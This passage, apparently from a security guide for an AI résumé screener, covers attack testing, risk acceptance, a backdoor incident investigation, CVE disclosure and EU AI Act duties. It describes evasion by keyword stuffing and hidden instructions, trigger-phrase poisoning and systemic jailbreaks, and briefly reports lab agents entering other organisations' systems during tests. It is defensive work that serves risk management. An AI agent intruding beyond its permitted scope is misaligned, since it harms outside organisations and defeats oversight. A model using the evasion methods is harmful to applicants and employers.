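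Srivastava and colleagues find that safeguards and tests concentrate on English text, with too little attention to images, audio and agents. They also find that tests with a single exchange overestimate how well a system holds up over a longer conversation. Their own review has a similar bias, as it includes only open-access papers in English and concentrates on language models. None of the five red-teaming benchmarks it describes would help test for dishonest interviewers.

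The employer will therefore have to design some tests itself. If it receives applications in Spanish, it should test in Spanish. Software can upload hundreds of doctored files, but an experienced recruiter is more likely to know what a believable false interview report looks like. Srivastava and colleagues similarly recommend automating routine tests and using people to test complex or novel attacks.

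Testers should record any case where an adaptive test is not possible. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests defences against an adversary who knows each one, and identifies the one defence that the researchers lacked the resources to test this way. Readers can then discount that result, which would otherwise look as strong as the rest.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after testing, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. NIST's January 2026 outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems*, suggests that an organisation's quality metrics can include resilience against known attacks, but the organisation has to choose the figures and who applies them.

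The person who signs should be able to switch off the screener and pay for a better control. For the employer, this is the executive responsible for the system. The risk owner prepares the case and may sign for minor risks, but should not sign alone for an attack that could harm many applicants. The vendor cannot sign because it owns none of the register entries. Applicants bear much of the harm without having agreed to it, which is a good reason to set stricter thresholds for risks that fall on them.

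Suppose the screener passes the test with hidden text but fails the one with visible keywords, with 14 successes against a limit of 10. The employer adds a step in which a recruiter reads every résumé in the "interview" band before sending an invitation. It then repeats the whole test with new résumés and counts invitations. The record might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 edition, NISTAML.022, Evasion: an applicant fills a weak résumé with visible keywords |
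| System | Model version 7, with a recruiter reading every résumé in the "interview" band |
| Tester's access and budget | One upload per application, two days to prepare, knowledge of the job advertisement |
| Threshold | At most 10 in 100, set on 2 March |
| Results | 14 in 100 on 9 March, without the recruiter's check; 4 in 100 on 20 March, with it (95% upper bound about 9%) |
| Not tested | Résumés in other languages; attackers who practise on the vendor's trial version |
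| Who bears the harm | Applicants who lose an interview to a weaker candidate |
| Decision | Accepted by the executive responsible, by name |
| Expiry | The next model update, or 20 September if that comes first |

The failed test stays in the record because it shows that the result depends on the recruiter's check. If the company later drops that check, anyone who reads the entry will know that the acceptance no longer holds.

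An acceptance, like an approval at one of the gates, expires when the version it covers is replaced or on a set date. NIST suggests repeating vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The employer can use the same triggers for its acceptances, and add another for when someone publishes an attack that defeats one of its controls. When an acceptance expires, the executive should have to sign again or stop using the screener.

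### When to redesign or not deploy

Sometimes testing and filtering cannot bring the risk below the threshold. For prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest assuming that the attack will succeed and designing the system to limit what the model can then do. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues that lasting defences tend to depend on things an attacker cannot easily manipulate, such as the source of a piece of information.

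The employer has several such options:

- It could stop updating the model from interview outcomes. A dishonest interviewer would then have no way to poison it, though the model would slowly go out of date.
- It could score only fixed fields, and confirm degrees with the universities that awarded them. Barach cites evidence that false qualifications can work better than hidden instructions, and no filter for hidden text would catch a false degree in plain sight.
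- It could use the scores only to decide which applications recruiters read first, with a rule that somebody reads all of them. A doctored résumé might jump the queue, but nobody would lose a job because of it.

Each of these uses up some of the time the screener was supposed to save. If too little of that saving is left, the employer should not deploy the screener. A firm that receives 300 applications a year could have a recruiter read them all in a few days, so it would have little need to accept a 45% upper bound on poisoning. A larger employer should also refuse to deploy the screener if the vendor allows no testing, a successful attack could harm many applicants, and nobody could find those applicants afterwards.

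### Signs that testing has failed

A report that counts tested techniques as coverage is a warning sign. The count gives one cursory attempt at an attack the same weight as 300 adaptive ones, and the untested attacks may be the ones that matter, so "We have tested 12 of the 15 predictive attacks" does not mean 80% protection. The owner should report the number of trials, the strongest attack and the result for each entry.

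Another problem is repeating a test until the system passes. A control that lets through 3% of attacks has about a 5% chance of blocking all 100 attacks in a test. If the team can run the test five times and keep the best result, that chance rises to about 22%. The team has to record every run, including any stopped early because they were going badly.

A version that allows 14 successes against a limit of 10 has failed, and the employer should not raise the limit afterward to pass it, even though that will be tempting. A limit of 15 may be more realistic, since the first threshold was partly a guess. The employer can change the threshold for the next version, with a written reason and the approval of someone who is not under pressure to release the screener. An executive who wants to release the failed version anyway should have to sign a record stating that it failed.

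## Handling incidents and updating the register

Once the screener is in use, the employer will learn things about the attacks listed in its register that it could not have learned from testing. A recruiter may report a strange ranking, the vendor may send a warning, or another company may describe an attack on a similar product. The register stays accurate only if someone follows up each report and corrects the entries it affects.

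The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, gives detailed guidance on this work in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework covers language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and agents, so an employer with a predictive screener has to adapt it.

### Tracing one alert

In the backdoor example, a recruiter wonders in November why the screener ranked a September applicant so high. Suppose the recruiter reports this to the IT security manager. An automatic alarm would probably have missed the high ranking, because one odd ranking among thousands hardly changes the overall pattern of scores.

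How far the investigation gets depends on what the employer has logged. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the time, the person or program involved, the input, the output, the model's version and confidence, and a session number that links events in different systems. For the screener, this means keeping the uploaded file, the text the software extracted from it, and the exact score as well as the band. The coalition also wants organisations to track which user inputs end up in training data. The employer's record of the batches behind each model version covers part of this, but it should also identify the individual résumés and interview reports in each batch.

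The recruiter's report has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What the analyst would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The applicant lied | Old and new versions of the model both give a high score, and the claims in the résumé are false |
| Evasion | Both versions give a high score, which falls when the analyst removes hidden text or stuffed keywords |
| Drift or ordinary retraining | The new version scores many similar résumés differently, and no single phrase explains it |
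| Backdoor | Only the new version gives a high score, and one phrase raises the scores of unrelated résumés |

To choose between them, the vendor first runs the résumé through the versions from before and after the July update. The analyst then deletes one phrase at a time and checks the score. Suppose removing the odd phrase lowers the score from 88 to 47, and adding it to 50 weak résumés moves 46 of them to "interview". The phrase works as a trigger, but it might be the name of a training course that several good candidates happened to take.

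The analyst searches the June batch for the phrase and finds it in seven résumés. The same interviewer praised all seven candidates, and colleagues who met two of them disagreed. HR now has good reason to question the interviewer, although the logs cannot establish a motive.

These tests need an account without the usual limit of 20 résumés a day. The employer should arrange this emergency access before an incident, as the coalition also advises.

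The coalition notes that a large drift in a model's inputs or outputs could come from poisoning or from a change in the outside world, so a drift measurement is only a reason to investigate. The framework includes a sample playbook for poisoned training data, written in CACAO, a format that lets software run the steps. The playbook scans the data for unusual labels and shifts in distribution, and ends after a person reviews the results. An employer that adopted it would still have to write the steps that follow a confirmed attack.

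#### Stopping the screener and cleaning the data

In the coalition's example division of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, and an engineer carries it out after consulting lawyers. The executive responsible for the screener could make the IT security manager the incident commander, with authority to suspend the screener without waiting for a meeting. Recruiters would read the applications themselves during a suspension. Only the vendor can restore the earlier version, and it must do so within the time agreed in the contract.

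The vendor should save a copy of the suspect model before restoring anything. The coalition recommends making such copies before containment, because a hasty rollback could destroy the evidence. The employer can still suspend the screener immediately, since this takes only staff time and doesn't change the model.

The false reports must also be removed from the training data, though deleting them does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them. The employer should set aside all of that interviewer's reports until somebody has checked them. The vendor then has to retrain from the last version trained without the false reports, and withdraw any later version built on the July model.

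Even honest interview reports written since July need another review, because the poisoned screener helped choose who got an interview. The new version has to pass the register's tests again before release, with the known trigger added. The employer should also search past applications for the trigger phrase and reconsider applicants who may have lost an interview to someone who used it.

#### Changing the rating

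The event goes into the register as NISTAML.023, Backdoor Poisoning, with the catalogue's edition, the affected model version and a plain description. The record should also include how certain each part is, for example "trigger confirmed, intent suspected". Any earlier acceptance of this risk by the executive lapses immediately.

The employer had rated poisoning 2 for feasibility and 2 for impact. The main control, an occasional comparison of interviewers' reports, missed seven false ones. If the employer now scores that control 0 and treats it as a core mitigation, feasibility rises to 3 and the product of the two ratings rises from 4 to 6. The employer can lower the rating again once a better check passes a test.

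The employer can also revise its estimate of how often poisoning succeeds, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 times a year. If attacks are independent and happen at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

The probability of at least one event over two years is about 9.5% at the low rate and 63.2% at the high one. An employer that had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of 0.632 ÷ (0.632 + 0.095), or about 87%. The calculation ignores every rate in between, and one event is not much evidence, but a plan that still relied on the lowest guess would be hard to defend.

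The coalition suggests reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it, looking for faults in the process more than for someone to blame, and adding the lessons to the risk register. A false alarm is worth recording there too. If drift caused it, the analyst's notes will save time when the next strange ranking appears.

### Learning from other organisations

A single employer will see very few attacks, so it also needs threat intelligence, which is organised information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the telecoms company Orange, reviews what is available for AI. It covers ATLAS; the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to compile from reports of harm; and AVID, an open database of weaknesses in AI systems. An employer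 would probably add CVE, the standard list of software flaws, and STIX, a format for exchanging threat data.

| Resource | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS case studies | Individual attacks, technique by technique | Unreported attacks, and how often each kind happens |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near-harms, with the date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people affected | In many entries, the technical cause |
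| AVID | Weaknesses, with the type of risk and the lifecycle stage | Most of the field, because it has few entries |
| CVE | Numbered flaws in particular software products | Most weaknesses of models |
| STIX 2.1 | Whatever threat data its users put into it | Standard ways to describe a model or a training set, which users have to add |

Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature of these sources. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents. It has optional fields for the kind of harm, the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure, but contributors fill them in inconsistently. The employer could learn how hiring systems have harmed applicants, but often couldn't tell whether a particular control would have helped.

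AVID is much smaller. It has 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, only two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that judged the sentiment of the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. A résumé screener might have a similar fault when it reads country names, so even a small database can be useful for finding tests.

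The employer cannot determine from any of these sources how likely an attack is. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", of which 53.6% targeted the model and 35.2% the data. ATLAS itself had only 57 case studies at the latest count, so most of the 500 must have come from elsewhere, and the percentages are no basis for a likelihood rating.

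#### Indicators that other organisations can use

An indicator of compromise is a trace that suggests an attack, such as the address of a criminal's server or the cryptographic hash of a malicious file. Krawczyk and colleagues list hashes for four malicious files from two model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An employer that runs the screener on its own servers could check its model files against such a list before loading them.

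Changing a single byte of a file gives it a different hash, so an attacker can easily avoid an exact match. Similarity hashing gives similar files similar codes, so software can compare two files by counting the bits that differ between their codes. Krawczyk and colleagues think such methods, some of them developed for ordinary malware, could also detect modified models and datasets. They leave the design and testing of indicators for AI to future work.

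Some indicators of an attack on AI are useless to other organizations. The odd phrase in the backdoor example works only on a model trained on the false reports, so another employer would gain nothing by searching for it. The attack method is still worth sharing. The text of a hidden instruction is also worth sharing, because applicants could try the same instruction on many employers.

The Coalition for Secure AI says the security community supports STIX 2.1 for this kind of exchange. It also advises removing personal data first, and gives this extra work as one reason companies share so little. For the screener, that means leaving out the applicant's and interviewer's names, and perhaps the whole résumé.

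US organisations can also send reports to CISA, the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes a voluntary process, separate from any legal duty to report, in which the agency sorts and analyses reports, adds information and passes them on. The agency's web form accepts reports of both incidents and vulnerabilities through an encrypted channel.

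### Why model weaknesses fit poorly into CVE

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list of security flaws. Each record numbers one flaw and names the affected product and versions, so users can check whether they have the flaw and install the fix. MITRE maintains the list with CISA's backing, and approved organisations, many of them software companies, assign the numbers.

If the screener's file reader runs code hidden in a damaged PDF, the flaw suits CVE well because the developer can name the affected versions and release a patch. Nobody can do this when a weak applicant can raise a score with well-chosen keywords. Retraining might make some keywords less effective and others more effective. An attack on a language model may also depend on the wording of the prompt and on instructions that each customer writes differently.

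Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a growing disconnect between AI security and the established ways of disclosing vulnerabilities. Some companies think most model weaknesses do not belong in CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for assigning a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. NVIDIA argues that membership inference fails both tests because the model is making predictions as designed and any model may leak in this way if access to it is unrestricted. It blames the application for allowing so many queries or showing such exact scores.

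The second test is more convincing. "Working as designed" would also excuse security flaws in conventional programs, which do exactly what their code specifies. But a record that classifiers are vulnerable to evasion would give the employer nothing to install or check. NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in keeping them off the list, although under its argument CVE numbers would go to software frameworks, which it also makes.

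NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately backdoored through its training data. The poisoned weights are a specific file that users could identify and replace. The screener's July version might qualify, but only one employer uses that copy, so a public number would help nobody else.

OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers mainly for software it distributes and generally not for flaws on its own servers. Its policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, and asks people to report those through other channels. If the vendor hosting the screener had a similar policy, it could fix a serious flaw without any public record, and the employer would know only if the contract required the vendor to disclose it.

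#### What CVE, CERT/CC and CISA have done

In December 2024 a CVE Program board member warned that without clear rules for AI, outside organisations might decide what CVE covered (CVE Program, 2024). The programme's AI working group then drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE numbers, with examples such as prompt injection and flaws in how software loads a model file. In October 2025 the group told the board that most problems arise in applications, not in the models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The board had still not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

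This position allows for many AI-related flaws. CWE, a companion list of software weakness types, includes prompt injection and advises developers to look for it using known attacks adapted to their own system (CWE, 2024). *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws not specific to AI, supply-chain flaws and adversarial attacks. An employer searching CVE for "AI" would find a similar mixture and have to sort it.

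CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, can assign its own identifying number to a problem that affects several companies. In April 2025, its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) assigned one number to weaknesses in eight AI services. This gave everyone a common way to refer to the problem, but six of the seven companies listed had provided no statement. The seventh, DeepSeek, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability.

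CERT/CC can also have trouble getting flaws in ordinary software fixed. Its *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes how a flaw in MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, can let text from a prompt lead to commands running on the computer. The flaw is specific enough for a developer to fix, but CERT/CC obtained neither a patch nor a statement.

A newer platform, FLARE-AI, lets anyone fill in a form about an AI flaw and send the resulting machine-readable report to developers, government agencies or incident databases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can also go to CERT/CC, whose staff can check whether other products share the flaw, coordinate disclosure and issue CVE numbers where appropriate. FLARE-AI is the most promising of these efforts for weaknesses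 in models, because a report can reach the affected companies even if the flaw doesn't get a CVE number.

Much of the recent work on AI and CVE concerns a different problem, the use of AI tools to find flaws in ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports an average of 174 new CVE records a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. CISA wants AI companies more closely involved in the programme. Under the CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, such companies may assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover in other suppliers' products. They must validate the findings and, if the supplier cannot assign numbers itself, give it 72 hours to get one elsewhere.

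More CVE records do not necessarily mean more danger to the employer. Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that a CVE record identifies a flaw but does not show whether an organisation should fix it first. The employer should use CVE for the software around the screener, such as the file reader, and rely on tests and notices from the vendor for the model.

### Incidents without an attacker

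In 2026 several AI laboratories reported that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. These events do not fit easily into a catalogue of attacks, because nobody outside the laboratories had directed the agents to enter those systems.

An organisation whose systems an agent has entered can still use ATLAS or ATT&CK. It has to find out how the agent got in, what it reached and how to remove it, much as it would with a human intruder. A technique code can describe what the agent did, provided nobody reads the code as proof of a hostile plan.

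The laboratory has a harder task, because it needs to record why its agent acted as it did. The NIST taxonomy describes an attack by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and here those fields would be empty or misleading. The Coalition for Secure AI has an incident type called "Rogue Agentic AI" for agents that take unexpected actions. Its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks", so the same label would cover both a minor nuisance and a break-in.

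Schemes based on harm work better. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, which requires someone who was harmed, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. None of these depends on an attacker. Another scheme, GMF, records the system's goal, the AI methods it used and the cause of the failure. The laboratory could enter an agent's assigned task as the goal and a badly isolated test environment as a cause.

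If an HR clerk accidentally swapped the "hired" and "rejected" columns in a batch of data used to update the résumé screener, the updated model would behave as if somebody had poisoned it. The employer would need to roll it back and clean the data, as it would after an attack. But recording the event as Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013) would make attacks look more common than they are.

The employer can avoid this by recording the effect, the cause and the intent in separate fields. The clerk's mistake would be recorded as "reversed outcomes in training data; columns swapped; no intent", with NISTAML.013 listed only as a related attack. The intent field also needs an "unknown" option, because an investigation may establish that records were false but not whether anyone lied. As entries accumulate, the employer can use them to decide whether to spend more on catching dishonest interviewers or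 on checking spreadsheets.

### When the catalogue changes

The register goes out of date even when nothing has happened to the screener, because the catalogues change. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025. Last Week in AI (2026), a weekly digest, reports 84 for February 2026, with additions such as "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" and "Escape to Host". If the two figures are comparable, ATLAS gained a net 18 techniques in about five months.

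The employer should record which ATLAS release it used, keep a copy, and compare it with a newer release at set times, such as before each model update. It does not need to rebuild its register every month. ATLAS is available as a data file, so a short script can list new codes, missing codes, and codes whose name or description has changed. Somebody then checks only the new techniques that are possible with the available access to the screener, and the register entries that use a missing or altered code. The two additions above would take a minute to dismiss, since the screener has no agents.

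A script that compared only the codes would miss the third list. AML.T0018, which kept its number when MITRE renamed it, is a documented example. The new name, Manipulate AI Model, is broader, since somebody can manipulate a model without planting a backdoor. If the employer had matched its model poisoning entry to this technique, the record of the change might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original match | AML.T0018, Backdoor ML Model, with the release used at the time |
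| Current match | AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model, release 2026.07 |
| Difference | The name now covers changes to a model other than backdoors |
| Effect on the register | Match kept, after reading both definitions; ask the vendor about other kinds of tampering |
| Effect on the rating | None, because the screener and its controls have not changed |
| Checked by | IT security manager, with the date |

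A new name does not make an attack easier, so the release alone should not change the rating. The rating can change if the review reveals a danger that the employer had overlooked.

Dates are not always enough to identify a version. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is dated 27 October 2025 on its cover and 27 October 2026 on an inside page. The cover also has a version code, which is safer to record.

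The register should keep the old identifiers beside the new ones, because past incident reports, test results and contracts will still contain them, and the employer cannot rewrite its vendor's documents. An old incident should also keep its original code, with any new code added next to it. Otherwise, a count of backdoor incidents could rise from one year to the next only because somebody had moved older cases into a broader category.

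## Using the same records for standards and law

The employer built its register to protect one system, but auditors and regulators ask for much of the same information. A client may want the company to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. If the company recruits in the EU, its screener also comes under the EU's AI Act. Separate risk assessments would soon contradict one another, so it makes sense to keep one set of records and note which requirements each record helps to meet. Some requirements call for information that an attack register does not contain.

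### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090

Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define an AI risk assessment process that should give consistent and comparable results when repeated. The organisation uses this process to identify its risks, judge how likely each one is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society, and compare the results with its own criteria. It then chooses controls, checks them against the 38 in Annex A, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or excluded each one. The clause also requires a separate assessment of the system's impact on people. Clause 8 requires the organisation to repeat these assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes.

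ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of method open, as Huwyler points out in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. It has no list of attacks, fixed rating scale or maximum level of risk. The employer could use feasibility scores, monetary estimates or a three-point scale. An auditor would mainly check that the employer had followed its own process, so a company that consistently underrated its risks might well pass.

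The employer's written scoring rules suit the requirement for repeatable results. The employer still has to write a statement of applicability, because that statement is about controls and its reasons for dropping attacks cannot replace it. Huwyler links some threats to ISO/IEC 42001 controls, such as poisoning to "Control 6.3.1" and drift to "Control 6.4.1", but these numbers do not appear to match Annex A, so the employer should look up each control in the standard before putting it in an audit file.

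A certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the model. If the vendor has one, the employer should check that its scope includes the team that builds the screener. Even then, the certificate would not show how the screener handles a doctored résumé.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers the attacks themselves. The final version, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October 2026. The stated scope of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), is to explain the consequences of threats throughout the lifecycle and how to detect and mitigate them. It is for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI. Organisations can't be certified against the standard because it is guidance, and the employer would still have to work out which threats apply. The employer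 could consult it at the next review of its controls, much as it used the OWASP AI Exchange.

### The AI Act's security duties

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and its Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Most duties for such systems fall on the provider, in this example the vendor, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The employer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

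Three articles matter most for the register:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management system that runs throughout the lifecycle. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It also has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand.
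- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.
- **Article 17** requires a documented quality management system. It includes procedures for testing, data management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents, and sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

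Article 15 brings several classes of attack from the research literature into EU law. The provider still has to decide which ones apply and what level of protection is appropriate. The article sets no maximum attack success rate for a résumé screener.

It also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. An applicant may upload a résumé and an interviewer may file a report, so a vendor might argue that neither is unauthorised. Either attack could lead the employer to hire the wrong person, so it should keep both on its register however lawyers settle this question.

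The employer has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The employer can be fined for a breach, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

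If the employer moved the screener to its own servers and retrained it, the employer could become the provider, because a deployer takes on that role when it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the original provider planned and documented in its first conformity assessment do not count as substantial. The employer should ask the vendor which kinds of retraining it planned for, and check the answer at the model-change gate.

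#### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

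Systems already on the market before the relevant date are subject to the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly. The employer's screener might qualify for this exemption, but the vendor updates it twice a year, so the employer would be unwise to rely on staying exempt for long. Retraining the same model on new interview reports probably doesn't change the design significantly, but replacing it with a language model probably does.

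### The draft cybersecurity standard

Article 15 leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The May draft of this standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is numbered prEN 18282. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, lists 15 July as the end of the public enquiry. According to its cover, the draft may change and should not be referred to as a European Standard, so a vendor cannot yet use it to claim the presumption.

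CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. This would give companies a standard sooner, but the first edition could contain mistakes that reviewers had already pointed out.

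The draft groups measures against each class of attack under the five verbs in Article 15. The employer and vendor could arrange their measures against poisoning in the same way:

- **Prevent**: somebody who does not interview approves each batch of reports.
- **Detect**: an analyst compares the interviewers' reports.
- **Respond**: the IT security manager suspends the screener.
- **Resolve**: the vendor retrains the model without the false reports.
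- **Control**: recruiters read every highly ranked résumé before inviting anyone.

"Control" has a narrower meaning here than in SP 800-53. In the draft, it means a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. Some of the attack names also differ from those in the register:

| Term in Article 15 | Closest register entry | Difference to record |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024) and Backdoor Poisoning (.023) | The draft also includes tampering with data that a model retrieves in use |
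| Model poisoning | Model Poisoning (.051) | The Act refers to pre-trained components used in training; the register also covers later tampering at the vendor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Evasion (.022) | The draft defines an adversarial example by a small change to the input, so a résumé stuffed with keywords fits "model evasion" better |
| Confidentiality attacks | Membership Inference (.033) | The draft also includes model extraction, which the employer dropped |
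| Model flaws | None | A flaw is a weakness, not an attack |

The draft has clauses on attackers' knowledge, acceptance criteria and events that should trigger new tests, all of which the employer already records. Providers may use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the alternatives in the technical documentation. A vendor might use this exception to avoid an expensive poisoning test, so the employer should ask to see the justification.

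Companion drafts cover the other two articles. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in the same month. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), prEN 18286, covers quality management for the purposes of the Act and is planned for publication on 31 January 2027. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 17, although much of the work is the same. Following ETSI EN 304 223, from which the employer took its lifecycle phases, does not create one either.

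### What the employer's records cover

The same records can support a certification audit and help show that the screener meets the Act:

| Record | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat register, with reasons for dropping other attacks | Risk assessment | Articles 9 and 15 | Risks that do not involve an attacker |
| Tests, with thresholds set beforehand | Monitoring and measurement | Articles 9 and 15 | Accuracy, and results for different groups of applicants |
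| Signed acceptances | Approval of residual risk | Article 9 | The vendor's own judgement, and the overall risk from all entries together |
| Owners and gates | Roles and responsibilities | Article 17 | The responsibilities of the vendor's managers and staff |
| Records of data batches and model versions | Controls on data | Articles 15 and 17 | Whether the data represents the people who apply |
| Incident records | Corrective action | Article 17 | Reports to the authorities |

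Because Articles 9, 15 and 17 apply to the vendor, the employer cannot satisfy them by filing these records. But it can send the vendor its test results and incident reports, which the vendor needs for its risk management. In return, the employer should ask for the parts of the vendor's technical documentation that cover poisoning and the origin of the model. These might finally provide some evidence for the Model Poisoning entry.

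#### Harm without an attack

Article 9 applies to risks to fundamental rights whether or not anyone attacked the system. For example, Amazon's experimental recruiting tool systematically undervalued female applicants, although nobody had poisoned its training data or altered a résumé. The employer's register would therefore not have included this bias.

The screener could develop a similar fault by learning from its own results. If it gives low scores to people with a gap in their employment, few of them will get an interview, and the next batch will contain few reports that could correct those scores. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Comparing interviewers' reports would not reveal this problem, because every report could be honest.

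The employer needs a second list for such harms. The list can use the same columns for the owner, stage, test, threshold and acceptance, but its entries won't come from an attack catalogue. One entry might be "qualified applicants with employment gaps get low scores". To test it, recruiters could read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores and count how many deserved an interview. The sample must include people with and without gaps so the employer can compare their rejection rates.

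Similar tests for sex or ethnicity require personal data that the employer may not normally collect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this processing. The employer should get legal advice before asking applicants for the information.

### Whether compliance brings security

An employer could have all of this paperwork in order and still have a screener that is easy to fool. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) audited three voluntary documents that organisations sometimes use as security guides: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection toolkit of Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). They concluded that complying with these documents does not guarantee security.

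Five researchers read the documents line by line for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. They kept only the concerns they could agree on. Their agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, between 0.84 and 0.90. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, and the researchers removed any that fewer than three experts supported. This left 136 concerns, such as the undefined phrase "acceptable limits" in the NIST framework.

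For each concern, the researchers multiplied a probability from 1 to 5 by a severity from 1 to 4. From these scores and the four root causes to which they assigned the concerns, they calculated several measures:

| | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Average risk score (maximum 20) | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
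| Compliance-Security Gap | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Gap recalculated from the paper's severity counts | 63% | 63% | 61% |

#### What the scores measure

Madhavan and colleagues describe the gap as the share of high-risk concerns that a document leaves unaddressed. But their formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns, regardless of whether anyone addressed them. A document whose only concern is serious would have a gap of 100%, while one with 50 serious concerns and 50 minor ones would have a gap of 50%.

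The published percentages also do not match the paper's counts. The researchers rated 49 of the NIST framework's 78 concerns as high or extremely high, which is 63%. The discussion section gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%. The recalculated gaps are nearly the same for all three documents, so there is no basis for saying the ICO toolkit has the largest.

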